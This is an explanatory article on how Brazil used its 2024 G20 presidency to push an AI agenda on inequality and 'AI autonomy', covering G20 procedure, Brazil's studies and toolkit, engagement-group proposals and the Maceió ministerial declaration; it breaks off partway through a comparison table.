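# Artificial intelligence in Brazil's 2024 G20 presidency

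## How the G20 works and why Brazil put AI on its agenda

The Group of Twenty (G20) is a forum in which the governments of large economies discuss shared problems and publish what they can agree on. Its members are 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union, which together produce about 85% of the world's GDP. Brazil held the presidency from 1 December 2023 to 30 November 2024 and made artificial intelligence (AI) one of four subjects for the group's digital ministers. The G20 already had principles on how to keep AI systems trustworthy. Brazil also wanted it to discuss who owns the data and computers needed for AI, who has the skills, and what countries without these can do.

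The G20 started in 1999 as a meeting of finance ministers and central bankers. After the 2008 financial crisis, the United States proposed that heads of state and government take part, and in Pittsburgh in 2009 the leaders made the G20 their main forum for economic and financial cooperation (MISE, Italy's ministry of economic development, 2021). The G20 has no founding treaty and cannot make law. It also has no permanent staff, so the member that holds the presidency does most of the work of running it.

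### What a presidency controls

Digital and AI policy belongs to the Digital Economy Working Group (DEWG), where officials from the member governments prepare texts for their ministers. The G20 (2021) set out the group's rules in terms of reference annexed to the declaration that digital ministers adopted in Trieste, Italy. The presidency chairs the group, calls at least two meetings a year and develops the agenda "at its discretion", though it must consult the previous and next presidencies (the three form the Troika) and needs the consensus of the members. It may also hear from guest countries, international organisations and the engagement groups, the official side groups for business, labour, civil society and others. In practice, the presidency also writes the first draft and recruits international organisations as knowledge partners to supply research. For AI in 2024, Brazil chose UNESCO,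 the UN agency for education, science and culture.

Officials in the working group negotiate a draft over several months, and ministers then settle any remaining points and adopt a declaration. The sherpas, who are the leaders' personal representatives, then negotiate the leaders' own declaration, which covers subjects from debt to health and has room for only a few lines on each. The working group reports upwards every year, but leaders don't have to repeat what their ministers agreed, so a point can be shortened or dropped from the leaders' declaration.

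The G20 adopts texts by consensus, so any member can hold up a declaration over a phrase. According to the G20's *DEWG*, a background note in Portuguese from Brazil's presidency, members could not agree during Indonesia's presidency in 2022 on how the ministers' declaration should mention the war in Ukraine, so they never endorsed the package of digital measures that the working group had discussed. Indonesia issued a chair's summary instead, which commits no other member. As president in 2024, Brazil could choose the subject and write the first draft, but any of the 20 other members could object to the wording.

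### Why the verbs matter

G20 declarations are not legally binding, but officials still spend days on single words. Daniel Cavalcanti of Brazil's Ministry of Communications explained why in *Grupo de economia digital do G20 apresenta os primeiros resultados*, a report by the state IT company Serpro on the first 2024 meeting of the Digital Economy Working Group (DEWG). He described the G20 as a place for building narratives and seeking consensus. The tactical aim is to reach agreement there, he said, because what passes in the G20 stands a better chance in any other multilateral forum.

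The verb indicates how much members have agreed to. If they "welcome" a proposal, they approve of it, at least in general terms, while if they "take note" of it, they record that it exists. "Acknowledge" usually falls in between, meaning that members accept that a fact or a piece of work exists without promising to back it. This ranking is a diplomatic custom, not a written rule, so comparing verbs within one text is safer than comparing them across years.

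In the 2023 New Delhi declaration, for example, G20 leaders responded differently to India's three proposals on digital public infrastructure, meaning shared systems for things like digital identity and payments. They welcomed a voluntary framework for such systems and India's plan for an online repository of them. They only took note of the One Future Alliance, a scheme to give low- and middle-income countries technical help and "adequate funding support". The proposal that involved funding got the weakest wording, though the leaders gave no reason for this.

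### What Brazil inherited

Brazil's background note traces the G20's digital agenda to a single paragraph in the 2015 leaders' declaration. Ministers first mentioned AI in 2018, under Argentina's presidency, but only in passing, alongside blockchain and the internet of things. The G20 AI Principles came a year later, when trade and digital ministers met in Tsukuba, Japan, on 8 and 9 June 2019. *Digital Economy*, the official G20 Brasil web page about the working group, wrongly dated the ministers' approval of AI principles to 2018, although the background note and the principles themselves give the correct year.

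Ministers drew the principles from a recommendation that the OECD had adopted in May 2019, as Digital Watch's *G20 Digital Economy Ministers endorse AI principles* records. The OECD is a group of mostly rich countries, and Brazil is not a member. Section 1 covers how people should build and run AI, which should serve inclusive growth and sustainable development, respect human rights and fairness, be open enough for people to understand and challenge its results, work safely, and have someone accountable for it. Section 2 makes recommendations to governments on research, infrastructure, regulation, skills and international cooperation.

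In the opening line of its AI principles, the G20 (2019) "supports" Section 1 but only "takes note of" Section 2. This matters for what Brazil tried to do five years later, because reducing inequality is a goal in Section 1, but nearly everything about how to do it (representative open datasets, access to digital infrastructure, ways of sharing AI knowledge) is in Section 2. In 2020, under Saudi Arabia's presidency, digital ministers supported both sections, according to the text published by Eye of Riyadh. Each member committed to advance the principles "in accordance with national priorities", which leaves every government free to decide what that involves.

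In Trieste in 2021, Italy's presidency made the Digital Economy Task Force a permanent working group, according to the Italian government's *The Declaration of G20 Digital Ministers* (2021). The terms of reference date the task force to 2017. Later in 2021, UNESCO's members adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. Like the G20 AI Principles, it is not binding, but almost every country belongs to UNESCO, and the Recommendation treats development and international cooperation as a separate policy area. Governments that found the OECD's text too narrow could now cite this one. The 2023 New Delhi declaration included a paragraph on AI that reaffirmed the 2019 principles, so Brazil did not have to argue that AI belonged in a leaders' declaration.

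Indonesia, India, Brazil and South Africa held the presidency in turn from 2022 to 2025, so all three members of the 2024 Troika were developing countries. The Datasphere Initiative's *Summary Digital Dialogues Thinking Together about the G20 Digital Agenda* (2024) described the four countries as major economies of the "Global South". The term is a loose political name for developing countries, in contrast to the richer Global North. It has no set membership and covers both India, which has a large software industry, and countries where most people are offline.

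Some people described the purpose of this run of presidencies in more confrontational terms than others. In *Exploring Opportunities in the Digital Economy and AI at the G20*, Bioni, Pigatto and colleagues, who led the think tanks' digital task force, saw the Troika as taking on injustices that arise from technologies made in the Global North. Cavalcanti, in G20 Brasil's *Brasil bets on digital inclusion to reduce inequalities* (2024), wanted to use the presidencies to advance themes that serve both developed and emerging countries. Officials who need the consent of the United States, Japan and the European Union have good reason to prefer Cavalcanti's version.

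### Four themes and four meetings

Brazil gave its presidency three overall priorities, which it listed in Brazil's *ITU Participation in the Work of the Digital Economy Working Group (DEWG)* (2024), a report to the UN's telecommunications agency. They were the fight against hunger, poverty and inequality; sustainable development in its economic, social and environmental dimensions; and reform of international governance. The DEWG's themes follow from the concern with inequality more than from anything else. In the wording that the G20 (2024) finally used, they were:

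- digital inclusion, universal and meaningful connectivity
- digital government and inclusive digital public infrastructure
- integrity of information online and trust in the digital economy
- artificial intelligence for inclusive sustainable development and inequalities reduction

In May the AI theme had still lacked the word "inclusive".

According to G20 Brasil's *Digital Economy WG*, Brazil's Ministry of Communications coordinated the Digital Economy Working Group together with three other ministries (foreign affairs, science and technology, and management and innovation in public services), the president's communications secretariat and the president's chief of staff. The justice ministry, the data protection authority and the telecommunications regulator also took part. Ambassador Luciano Mazza de Andrade, who ran the foreign ministry's department for science, technology and intellectual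 property, chaired the group.

Mazza's team presented its plans to about 150 people from companies, universities and civil society on 25 January 2024. The first official meeting took place online on 31 January and 1 February. Delegates met in person in Brasília from 18 to 20 April, a day after a public seminar on AI. (Brazil's report to the telecommunications agency gives the dates as 11 to 13 April, but Serpro's *Grupo de Economia Digital do G20 confirma estratégia de desenvolvimento tecnológico* also gives 18 April as the opening day.) By then Brazil had shown the other members a first draft of the ministerial declaration. They worked on it again in São Luís from 11 to 13 June, and for the last time in Maceió from 9 September. Ministers adopted the Maceió declaration on 13 September, and leaders met in Rio de Janeiro on 18 and 19 November.

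In Maceió, Mazza told the presidency's news service that members had received Brazil's topics well and that the main framework was almost finished, although views still differed on details of the text. A chair would be expected to sound positive in the week of the deadline. But those details mattered, because the wording of a non-binding document is most of what members can gain by negotiating it.

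### The case for an AI theme

Brazil's presidency explained the AI theme on its web page about the working group. It said that debate about AI was intense but focused on generative models, which produce text and images, and on ethical and responsible use. In its view, the debate paid too little attention to "the concentration of capacities, datasets, and infrastructure in a few actors", and so did not reflect the world's diversity of languages, cultures, races and places. At the first meeting, according to Serpro, Renata Mielli of the science ministry said that Brazil wanted to reduce inequality in the AI production chain, which is concentrated not just in a few countries but in a few companies.

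The complaint was a fair description of the G20's own texts. The leaders at New Delhi had promised to share AI's benefits equitably, but their list of issues to address, which included human rights and data protection, left out who owns the computing power.

The theme did, however, combine the aim of using AI better with that of spreading the capacity to build it. G20 Brasil's *Digital Economy WG presents priorities to civil society* (2024) emphasised governments and companies using AI to improve the lives of marginalised people, and training data that represents local conditions. A government can commit to better use of AI and still buy every system from abroad. Spreading the capacity to build AI is much harder, because somebody has to share or pay for computing power, data and training, and some G20 governments are home to the companies that now hold them. One would expect governments to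 agree easily on better use, but some to resist spreading capacity.

### Lula's argument and Brazil's own AI plan

President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva presented AI as a matter of national self-respect. In March 2024 he asked the National Council of Science and Technology for a "genuinely Guarani" AI policy that Brazil could carry out and show to the world, Jornal da Chapada (2024) reported. Luis Fernandes, then acting science minister, remembered the word as "tupiniquim" in the Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2025), the record of a Senate hearing. Both words are names of indigenous peoples, used here to mean home-grown. When the plan came out on 30 July 2024, Lula asked why a country of 200 million people should not have its own AI, according to The Sociable, and spoke of jobs and of training millions of young people, according to MundoCoop.

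In the G20, Brazil's diplomats extended these remarks about Brazil to developing countries in general. They used the term AI autonomy, which means a country's ability to build AI with its own resources and decide its own rules for it. Brazil, with 200 million people and public research funds, can at least attempt that. Many smaller and poorer countries would need outside help.

The Brazilian Artificial Intelligence Plan sets aside R$23 billion for 2024 to 2028, about $4.4 billion at the exchange rate of August 2026. Fernandes told senators that this could not compete with the United States or China but was on a par with European programmes. It has 54 actions, and the money divides as follows:

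| Purpose | R$ billion |
|---|---|
| AI for business innovation | 13.79 |
| Infrastructure and development of AI | 5.79 |
| AI in public services | 1.76 |
| Training and skills | 1.15 |
| Applications already under way | 0.44 |
| Support for regulation and governance | 0.10 |

*Plano IA para o Bem de Todos*, a set of slides from the science ministry (MCTI), shows that more than half of the total, R$12.72 billion, is credit. Credit has also moved fastest. By the October 2025 hearing, two public lenders had supported about 600 company projects with R$5.7 billion. Separately, the Senate passed a bill to regulate AI in December 2024, but it was still pending in the lower house in May 2026, according to Jornal Empresas & Negócios (2026).

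The supercomputer, the plan's flagship project, has progressed more slowly. In October 2025 Fernandes described plans to buy a R$1.9 billion machine that would rank among the five most powerful in the world. By August 2026 the government was offering about R$1 billion for a machine in the top ten, and a further R$1.3 billion for a computing project in Rio de Janeiro with the Chinese companies Huawei and iFlytek. Ayres reported for Reuters that officials expected the American chipmaker Nvidia to win the supercomputer tender. The government said its strategy was "not to depend on a single company, technology or country". This is a more modest goal than building AI with Brazil's own resources, but probably a more realistic one.

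Even this has been delayed. The foundation that runs the tender first postponed the opening of bids from 8 October to 4 November 2026, after the presidential runoff, then suspended it on 29 October to revise the technical specifications. Bidders will get another 35 working days once the new version is published, so Queiroz (2026), in *Supercomputador de R$ 1 bilhão da IA brasileira pode ficar para 2027*, does not expect a supplier to be chosen before 2027.

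## Brazil's studies and the proposals of outside groups

Before ministers met in Maceió in September 2024, Brazil's presidency produced three documents on AI: a summary of a public seminar, a study of how governments use AI in public services, and a toolkit for assessing whether a country can develop its own AI. In the final weeks, unions, civil society organisations, think tanks, women's groups and companies added their own proposals.

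### The Brasília seminar

Brazil's science ministry held the seminar on 17 April, with support from UNESCO and from the engagement groups for business (B20), civil society (C20) and think tanks (T20). *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence for Social Equity and Sustainable Development*, the organisers' summary from the G20 Digital Economy Working Group, does not name the speaker for most arguments, so it is hard to tell a widely held view from one panellist's opinion.

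The discussion began with infrastructure. The organisers said, without giving a source, that 80% of data centres were in developed countries, and they considered the gap even wider for high-performance computers. They feared that developing countries would become "mere data exporters to the Global North". This resembles an old complaint about commodity trade, that a country sells its raw materials cheaply and buys back the finished product. Here the raw material is what people write, say and do online, and the finished product is an AI system that someone else owns.

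More data centres at home would not necessarily change this. A foreign company can own a data centre in São Paulo and decide what runs in it. The seminar's case for digital sovereignty was partly about that problem: a state controls its territory, but technology companies may make the decisions in its "digital territories". The proposed answer was strategic autonomy, meaning the ability to regulate and decide the essential aspects of the digital world. For developing countries, the organisers listed four priorities:

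- training qualified people
- writing and applying policies on data
- investing in computing infrastructure
- regulating platforms, services and data

The organisers wanted countries to combine autonomy with international cooperation. They called for voluntary technology transfer and for companies and universities to share resources across borders, so that researchers in poorer countries could join projects without emigrating. They also distinguished futuristic, very expensive AI from systems for farming, medical care or disaster management. This distinction affects the cost of autonomy, because a country needs far less computing power to build a good crop model than to compete with the largest AI companies.

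Language was another reason to build AI locally. Brazil has about 274 indigenous languages, down from an estimated 1,200 before European colonisation, and speech recognition systems cover them poorly. The organisers also called for AI development to protect the sovereignty of Indigenous and other minority groups. This is in slight tension with national sovereignty, since a government that gains control over data doesn't automatically give that control to the communities the data came from.

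### How governments already use AI

The G20 Digital Economy Working Group's *Mapping the Development, Deployment and Adoption of AI for Enhanced Public Services* (2024) came out in August. It covered the easier part of Brazil's theme, using AI well. Brazil's science ministry wrote it with UNESCO and NIC.br, which manages the country's internet domain names. They sent governments a questionnaire on ethics, opportunities, applications and training, which 17 G20 members and six guest countries answered.

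India, Mexico, South Africa and the European Union are not on the list of respondents. India and South Africa were Brazil's partners in the Troika. The study was meant to help reduce inequality between countries, but it lacked responses from three of the G20's large developing economies.

Nearly every respondent already used AI in government; only the African Union reported no use. France's tax department was testing software that finds undeclared swimming pools in satellite images. Germany used AI to identify businesses that needed safety guidance, so that inspectors could plan their visits. In Brazil, the Federal Court of Accounts was adopting ChatTCU, a customised language model that helps its staff write, translate and simplify texts. Saudi Arabia's Allam app, which answers questions in Arabic, is the example closest to Brazil's concern with local languages. The study was not designed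 to evaluate these systems, so it does not show whether they worked.

Ten of the 23 respondents had a strategy or provisions specifically for AI in the public sector, while the other 13 covered it in a broader national strategy. Twelve had provisions on ethical concerns in public services. Only nine governments addressed the possible effects on marginalised groups, Indigenous people and people with low incomes, although Brazil had put this subject in the title of its AI theme.

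One of the study's main findings is doubtful. The executive summary says that most countries had no government body responsible for developing and monitoring an AI strategy for the public sector. But no more than ten of the 23 respondents gave the same answer to that question, and the study describes bodies with this job in 12 countries, from Canada's Treasury Board to two federal councils in the United States. The questionnaire offered the answer "No, multiple ministries/bodies/institutions", so the summary may have counted shared responsibility as no responsibility. A safer conclusion is that many governments had no single body in charge.

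### What "AI autonomy" means

The G20 Digital Economy Working Group's *Toolkit for Artificial Intelligence Readiness and Capacity Assessment* (2024) followed in September and addressed who can build AI. In it, the same Brazilian bodies and UNESCO set out three aims: cooperation among G20 members, stronger local infrastructure and capability, and digital and AI autonomy.

AI autonomy covers both building AI and setting the rules for it. The paper describes the first part as a country developing AI "using its own infrastructure, datasets, workforce, and businesses". A government can have either part without the other. It can pass a strict AI law while renting all its computing power from abroad, or host many computers while following rules that others wrote. Most states would say they already have legal authority, which costs little. Productive capacity is expensive, and on a strict reading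 almost no country has all of it, since even American companies depend on chips made in Taiwan.

A footnote traces the idea of autonomy to the fear that suppliers will cut countries off from chips and other components, or that governments will lose control over citizens' data when it crosses borders. The paper also acknowledges the main objection, that markets may fragment and systems may stop working together if every country pursues autonomy alone. It therefore proposes combining autonomy with international cooperation.

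The survey replies show that other governments, including rich ones, wanted autonomy too. Canada had announced a C$2.4 billion AI package that included a "Sovereign Compute Strategy". France promoted "sovereign digital platforms" for its government's use of AI. India planned shared computing infrastructure with at least 10,000 graphics processors, the chips used for most AI work.

Brazil's own papers did not use the term "AI autonomy" consistently. The August study listed it as a risk to the integrity of government, using it to mean machines operating with little or no human oversight. A month later, Brazil used the same term for one of its three aims for countries.

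The toolkit's recommendations are also milder than its aims. It "urged" G20 members to set common guidelines for ethical and safe AI, but only "encouraged" them to invest in infrastructure and give targeted support to low- and middle-income countries, and it named no sum or fund. The heading of the third recommendation refers to regulatory frameworks for "digital and AI autonomy", but the text below it says "digital and AI empowerment" and adds that countries should conform to international standards. Members had commented on the work as it developed, which may explain the softer word, though the toolkit gives no reason.

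### How the toolkit works

The method comes from UNESCO's Readiness Assessment Methodology, a diagnostic tool that UNESCO launched in December 2022. It helps a government find out how well prepared it is to use AI ethically, as the UNESCO Recommendation asks. UNESCO's version has five dimensions. Brazil kept these and added national policies, which makes six:

- **National policies and strategies:** whether a country has an AI plan and who runs it
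- **Infrastructure:** internet access, data centres, cloud services and computing power
- **Scientific and educational capability:** research, patents, courses and skilled people
- **Law and regulation:** rules on AI, privacy and data
- **Society and culture:** inclusion, gender, language, health and the environment
- **Workforce:** jobs, hiring and AI skills

Brazil also added questions about how technology and skilled people are distributed, because the purpose was to find inequalities as well as ethical gaps.

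A government first answers a questionnaire about its laws, programmes and institutions. Analysts then add statistics from bodies such as the International Telecommunication Union, the OECD and the World Bank. They compare the two to look for gaps and for practices that other countries might copy, but do not calculate an overall score.

Seventeen G20 members and seven guest countries responded for the 2024 report. Mexico, South Africa, the European Union and the African Union did not, and none of the guests that responded was African. The toolkit's first results therefore include no responses from Africa, which might have had the most to gain from them.

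On paper, the members looked well prepared. Fifteen of the 17 had a national AI strategy, and the other two, Argentina and Australia, were still writing one. The definition of a strategy was fairly loose, however, since the document listed for the United States was a presidential executive order. All 17 reported data protection laws, and 14 had high-performance computers they could use for AI.

The statistics show much larger differences. The table gives the toolkit's figures for four members.

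| Measure | United States | China | India | Brazil |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Data centres, 2024 | 2,626 | 176 | 231 | 127 |
| Supercomputers, 2024 | 171 | 383 (wrong, see below) | 4 | 8 |
| Share of AI publications, 2022 | 11.7% | 21.7% | 6.0% | 1.2% |
| AI patents granted, 2021 | 9,447 | 1,407 | 42 | 39 |
| Share of contributions to AI projects on GitHub, 2022 | 14.5% | 2.5% | 23.4% | 4.3% |

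The data centre figures cover 16 G20 countries. The nine usually classed as developed had about 85% of the data centres, and the United States alone had more than half, so the seminar's figure of 80% was at least plausible. But the figures come from an online directory that counts sites regardless of size. It listed only three cloud providers in China and one in South Korea, which suggests that it misses a lot in Asia.

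The chart's figure for Chinese supercomputers cannot be right. Its source is the TOP500, a list of the world's 500 most powerful supercomputers, but the chart shows 554 for China and the United States combined. If the other countries' figures are correct, China had at most 152, which would put the United States ahead and make the toolkit's statement that China leads wrong. The comparison with Brazil and India hardly changes, because neither had more than eight machines on the list.

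China published nearly twice as large a share of AI research as the United States, but the United States had almost seven times as many patents. Brazil was far behind both countries on both measures. However, among the G20 countries listed, India ranked first and Brazil third for contributions to GitHub, a website where programmers share and improve code. Contributing code is different from designing a leading AI model, but these rankings suggest that India and Brazil lacked computers and capital more than programmers. If so, access to computing power would help them more than another basic skills programme.

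The questionnaire's results on international cooperation were probably the most useful to Brazil's negotiators. Asked for their international priorities, governments most often chose common standards, safety and risk management, followed by help for developing countries. The least popular option was sharing AI knowledge and making the technology open source, so that others could use and change it freely, even though this is one of the most direct ways to spread the ability to build AI.

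The report describes itself as an initial assessment that is not intended to rank or benchmark countries. That probably made it easier for governments to take part, but it also means that a finance ministry cannot use the toolkit to learn how much investment would be enough. Much of the evidence is what governments reported about themselves, and a "yes" to having a policy does not show its budget or effects. The chart in the section on research spending repeats an earlier chart about the quality of national statistics, which suggests haste.

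### What the outside groups asked for

The T20's digital task force spent much of the year looking for allies. According to T20 Brasil's *Task Force 05 Statement*, the task force's members drew on policy briefs and discussions at G20 side events. In August, the T20 and C20 (2024) published a joint text on digital policy. Brazilian and Indian organisations led the work for both groups. Bioni and colleagues saw the debate on AI and data as fragmented and wanted positions that several groups could share.

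The C20, the T20, the L20 (trade unions) and the W20 (women's groups) launched the resulting São Luís Declaration on 10 September. According to T20 Brasil's launch announcement, *São Luís Declaration* (2024), it was named after the city where the Digital Economy Working Group and a T20 conference on AI had both met in June.

The *São Luís Declaration*, issued by the C20, L20, T20 and W20, supported existing work by the OECD, UNESCO and the UN but called on governments to go further. The four groups asked G20 countries to fund developing countries' participation through official development aid, and they saw international and regional financial institutions as vital for AI research there. They also proposed a scientific panel on AI, modelled on the UN's climate panel and based in a country of the Global South. This request was more specific than anything in the toolkit's recommendations, although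 a Southern host would not by itself change who sits on the panel or who pays for it.

The B20 set out its position in B20 Brasil's *Inteligência Artificial em benefício da humanidade* (2024), a list of seven recommendations that companies and individuals could endorse. The two statements differ most on these points:

| Subject | São Luís Declaration | B20 |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Combine risk-based rules with a rights-based approach; require companies to publish impact assessments for high-risk uses | Risk-based rules that favour innovation; voluntary codes of conduct |
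| Data | Share the benefits of data, prevent private capture and reform intellectual property | Let data move across borders with common protections |
| Work | Collective bargaining, shorter hours without lower pay, and fair pay for data labelling | Retraining, and labour policies that raise productivity |
| Infrastructure | Development aid and international finance | Modern regulation and public-private partnerships |

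The two sides agreed on the need for wider internet access, less biased systems, clearer information for users, and training that combines study with work. They also wanted interoperability, meaning that different countries' AI rules should be compatible. A company can then sell the same product in several markets, and a small country doesn't have to write every rule itself. Governments had also put common standards at the top of their list, so this was the safest subject for a consensus text.

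The groups disagreed mostly about obligations. Unions and civil society wanted people to be able to contest automated decisions, and they wanted outside auditors and qualified researchers to examine companies' systems. The B20 also supported transparency, but through international frameworks and voluntary codes. Voluntary codes are quicker to agree on and easier to update when the technology changes, but a company with something to hide can decline to sign them.

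The think tanks introduced the idea of data justice, which in the São Luís Declaration means actively avoiding discrimination and recognising that power over data is unequal around the world. Heinrich Böll Stiftung's *Transformação Digital Inclusiva*, a summary of the T20 task force's recommendations, includes a call for a common G20 position on data. The four groups argued that large companies use trade secrets to keep data from others, which holds back innovation and makes AI systems impossible to explain. Brazil's own studies asked for less on data than the groups did. Its toolkit took a more conventional view of intellectual property and described patents as a source of legal security and a return on investment.

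The São Luís text also covered data labellers, whom the government studies largely overlooked. These workers mark up images, text and recordings so that AI systems can learn from them. The four groups described much of this work as extremely precarious and asked for fair pay. The issue is relevant to Brazil's argument about the AI production chain, because a developing country can join that chain and still get only its worst jobs.

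Neither statement mentions AI autonomy or digital sovereignty, so Brazil's most distinctive term went to ministers without explicit support in either text. The São Luís groups wanted much of what autonomy requires, including computing power, skills and public money, but they described these as matters of development and rights. The B20 preferred open data flows and compatible rules, which fit less easily with national control.

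Both statements also came late. G20 Brasil reported that the B20 gave its recommendations to India, Brazil and South Africa in Maceió on 9 September, alongside the working group's final technical meeting. The São Luís Declaration followed a day later, three days before ministers adopted their own text. Delegates had been working on a draft since April, so it was too late to add much that was new, although the groups had been able to argue their case at public events since the spring. They had more time to influence the leaders' declaration in November, and G20 Brasil later said debates in the L20 and other forums had contributed to that declaration's passage on AI.

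## The Maceió ministerial declaration

In Maceió on 13 September 2024, the G20's digital ministers adopted their first full declaration since Trieste in 2021. The war in Ukraine, rather than disagreement about technology, had caused the gap. After the 2022 Bali meeting, Indonesia's minister, Johnny Plate, wrote to his colleagues that they had broadly reached consensus on all the substantive issues. According to the G20's *Minister's Letter and Chair's Summary* (2022), some members thought the working group had no mandate to discuss geopolitics.

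In Bengaluru a year later, India narrowed the dispute to paragraph 24, on the war, and members unanimously agreed to everything else. According to footnotes in the G20's *Outcome Document and Chair's Statement* (2023), Russia rejected that paragraph but accepted the rest, and China considered a digital ministers' meeting the wrong place for geopolitics. The document fell just short of a declaration because India still had to issue part of it in its own name.

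### How Brazil kept the wars out of the text

At a meeting in Rio de Janeiro from 3 to 5 July 2024, the sherpas separated geopolitics from the other business of all Brazil's ministerial meetings, as the G20's *Brazilian proposal strives to unlock negotiations* (2024) describes. According to Reuters, Brazil's sherpa, Mauricio Lyrio, said that ministers' texts would no longer need geopolitical language and that every member had endorsed the arrangement. For each text that members agreed on, Brazil would issue a separate document about the conflicts.

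The Maceió document was a chair's statement of four short paragraphs. In it, Brazil's G20 presidency recorded that some members and other participants had given their views on Russia and Ukraine and on Gaza. Some wanted the G20 to deal with these issues because they affect the world economy, while others thought it was the wrong forum. Brazil didn't attribute these views to any country or take a side. It had used the same wording in a July statement from the G20 development ministers' meeting. Since the chair alone issued these statements, other members didn't have to agree on them.

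This only postponed the argument about the wars, which Brazil returned to the sherpas. But it meant a dispute about Ukraine could no longer block paragraphs about data and computers.

Renata Mielli, who negotiated the AI text for Brazil, said that countries including China and the United States had disagreed about AI, according to the Associated Press' *G20 nations agree to join efforts to fight disinformation and set AI guidelines*. She declined to give details. Santos (2024), who belonged to the C20's working group on technology, wrote in *G20 Brazil Summit* that differing national interests and levels of technological advancement had often complicated the talks on digital policy. By 11 September, two days before the ministers met, officials had agreed on a text.

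### What ministers agreed about AI

AI takes up seven of the declaration's 27 paragraphs. In the main text of the 2023 outcome document, ministers mentioned AI only to welcome Brazil's plan to work on it.

The copy of the declaration on the British government's website is incomplete. It omits all four annexes and paragraph 20, which is about inequality between developed and developing countries. The numbering jumps from 19 to 21, which suggests a publishing error rather than a British objection. Japan's communications ministry hosts the full declaration (G20, 2024).

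Ministers began the AI chapter by recognising that AI, if applied responsibly, "may act as a catalyst" for growth and inclusive sustainable development. They then reaffirmed the G20 AI Principles and the UNESCO Recommendation together. Reaffirming them together was useful to Brazil because the UNESCO text has a separate policy area on development.

They also acknowledged two resolutions that the UN General Assembly had adopted by consensus earlier in 2024. The United States had led work on the first, about safe, secure and trustworthy AI for sustainable development, and China had led work on the second, about international cooperation to build AI capacity. The paragraph therefore included an initiative from each of the two countries that Mielli named.

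Near the start of the declaration, ministers said they believed their discussions had given them insights for their "respective contributions" to the Global Digital Compact. Governments were still negotiating the compact, a UN agreement on digital cooperation, and adopted it nine days later. The word "respective" means that each government took its own position into the UN talks rather than a joint G20 one.

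#### Regulation

Ministers committed to AI policies that are "risk-based and human-centric, development-oriented, innovation-friendly". Risk-based rules impose more duties where the possible harm is greater, so a system that screens job applicants would face more requirements than a spam filter. "Innovation-friendly" means that the policies should not burden developers too much.

The wording is closer to the B20's position than to the São Luís Declaration, which paired risk-based rules with a rights-based approach. Ministers mentioned human rights, but as one of several legal frameworks that AI policy should respect, along with privacy, security and intellectual property. Because the sentence refers to the frameworks that apply in each country, the European Union, which had just passed a detailed AI law, and the United States, which had no comparable federal law, could both accept it without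 changing their laws.

#### Inequality between countries

In paragraph 20, ministers recognised an AI divide and the need to narrow disparities "within countries and between developed and developing countries". They also wanted developers to use varied and representative datasets, so that AI reflects different languages, cultures, places and races. Brazil had raised this complaint about AI since the start of its presidency, and in the declaration other members accepted it almost in Brazil's own words.

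Linguistic diversity in training data was also one of the easier points to accept, because a company can add Portuguese or Yoruba to its training data and sell the improved product, while the country that supplied the data may gain no more control. Ministers justified diversity as a way to avoid discrimination and bias, and did not say who should collect or own the data.

Paragraph 21 comes closer to Brazil's aims. Ministers noted "with concern" that AI could widen digital divides and called for international cooperation on capacity building, joint research, technology transfer and knowledge sharing. They wanted developing countries to participate in "the development, deployment and use" of AI. The word "development" matters most, because Brazil wanted these countries to build AI as well as buy it.

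Technology transfer means passing on the designs, software or know-how needed to make something. Ministers said it should be voluntary and "on mutually agreed terms", so the owner can refuse, charge a fee or attach conditions. The quoted phrase is common in UN texts, including the Sustainable Development Goals. Participants at Brazil's own seminar in April had also called for voluntary transfer, so the word "voluntary" does not show that other members forced Brazil to compromise.

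Ministers then stressed the importance of helping countries develop expertise by "harnessing data and compute resources", as well as open-source technologies and open data. This was a modest success for Brazil, since governments answering the toolkit's questionnaire had chosen knowledge sharing and open source least often as an international priority. But the sentence doesn't specify whose computing power a poor country should use to train and run AI. It could be a national supercomputer, time on a neighbouring country's machine or an ordinary contract with an American cloud company.

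The declaration also uses weaker verbs for capacity, technology and compute than for regulation. Ministers only called for cooperation in these areas and underscored its importance. By contrast, they committed themselves to risk-based policies, and to cooperation and "further discussions" about AI and inequality.

#### Brazil's own papers

Ministers mentioned Brazil's studies and seminar without expressing approval. They recorded that the presidency had "presented" the toolkit and "introduced" the study of AI in public services, and that the seminar in Brasília "was a chance" to discuss disparities. The only AI document they welcomed was Annex 4, a short paper on the resources countries need for AI.

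The ministers took note of the engagement groups' work and named six groups. The trade unions' L20 was not one of them, although the words "among others" could include it.

### AI in online information

The declaration's strictest language on AI is in paragraph 15, outside the AI chapter. Ministers wrote that AI in "information ecosystems" should be "ethical, transparent, auditable and accountable, with human oversight", especially when it personalises, moderates or generates content. Neither auditing nor human oversight appears in the AI chapter. These standards apply to AI in information ecosystems, such as the software that chooses posts for a social network's users, although the Associated Press reported them as guidelines for AI in general.

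Ministers also believed that technical standards for authenticating content and tracing its origin may help people identify AI-generated material. They wanted explanations of data, algorithms and moderation, but said these should respect intellectual property. That qualification gives companies some grounds for withholding details of how their systems work, a practice the São Luís groups had complained about.

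The paragraph belongs to the declaration's chapter on information integrity, which ministers defined as the result of an information ecosystem that provides reliable, diverse and accurate information "in a timely fashion". They linked its erosion to AI and to economic incentives online, and emphasised that platforms should be transparent and responsible.

João Brant, Brazil's secretary for digital policy, told the Associated Press that the G20 had never recognised the problem of disinformation or called for transparency and accountability from platforms. The presidency made a similar claim in the G20's *For the first time, the fight against disinformation...* (2024). The main texts from the digital ministers' 2022 and 2023 meetings do not mention disinformation, which fits the claim.

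The subject was sensitive that month because a justice of Brazil's Supreme Court had recently banned the social network X after a long dispute with its owner, Elon Musk, partly over X's reluctance to block certain users. Ministers avoided taking a position on such cases by asking for transparency "in line with relevant policies and applicable legal frameworks". Governments could accept this wording whether they regulated platforms strictly or hardly at all.

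Annex 3 lists policies that governments may choose from, including media literacy programmes, support for news and science, and giving independent researchers access to data from platforms and AI systems while protecting trade secrets. Another option is to encourage digital companies to publish their human rights due diligence, their checks on whether their products harm people's rights. This is fairly close to the São Luís groups' demand that companies publish impact assessments, but it is optional and covers only information integrity.

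### From autonomy to empowerment

Annex 4 and Brazil's toolkit both date from September 2024 and draw on UNESCO's work. Many of their sentences are nearly identical, so differences in wording are probably deliberate. The table compares the G20 Digital Economy Working Group toolkit that Brazil published with the annex that ministers welcomed.

| Subject | Brazil's toolkit | Annex 4 |
|---|---|---|
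| The problem | "concentrated markets", led by a few big corporations and countries | "not all countries have access to key enabling resources" |
| What countries need | Data, computing power, research and skills, among other things | Data, research and skills, among other things, but no mention of computing power |
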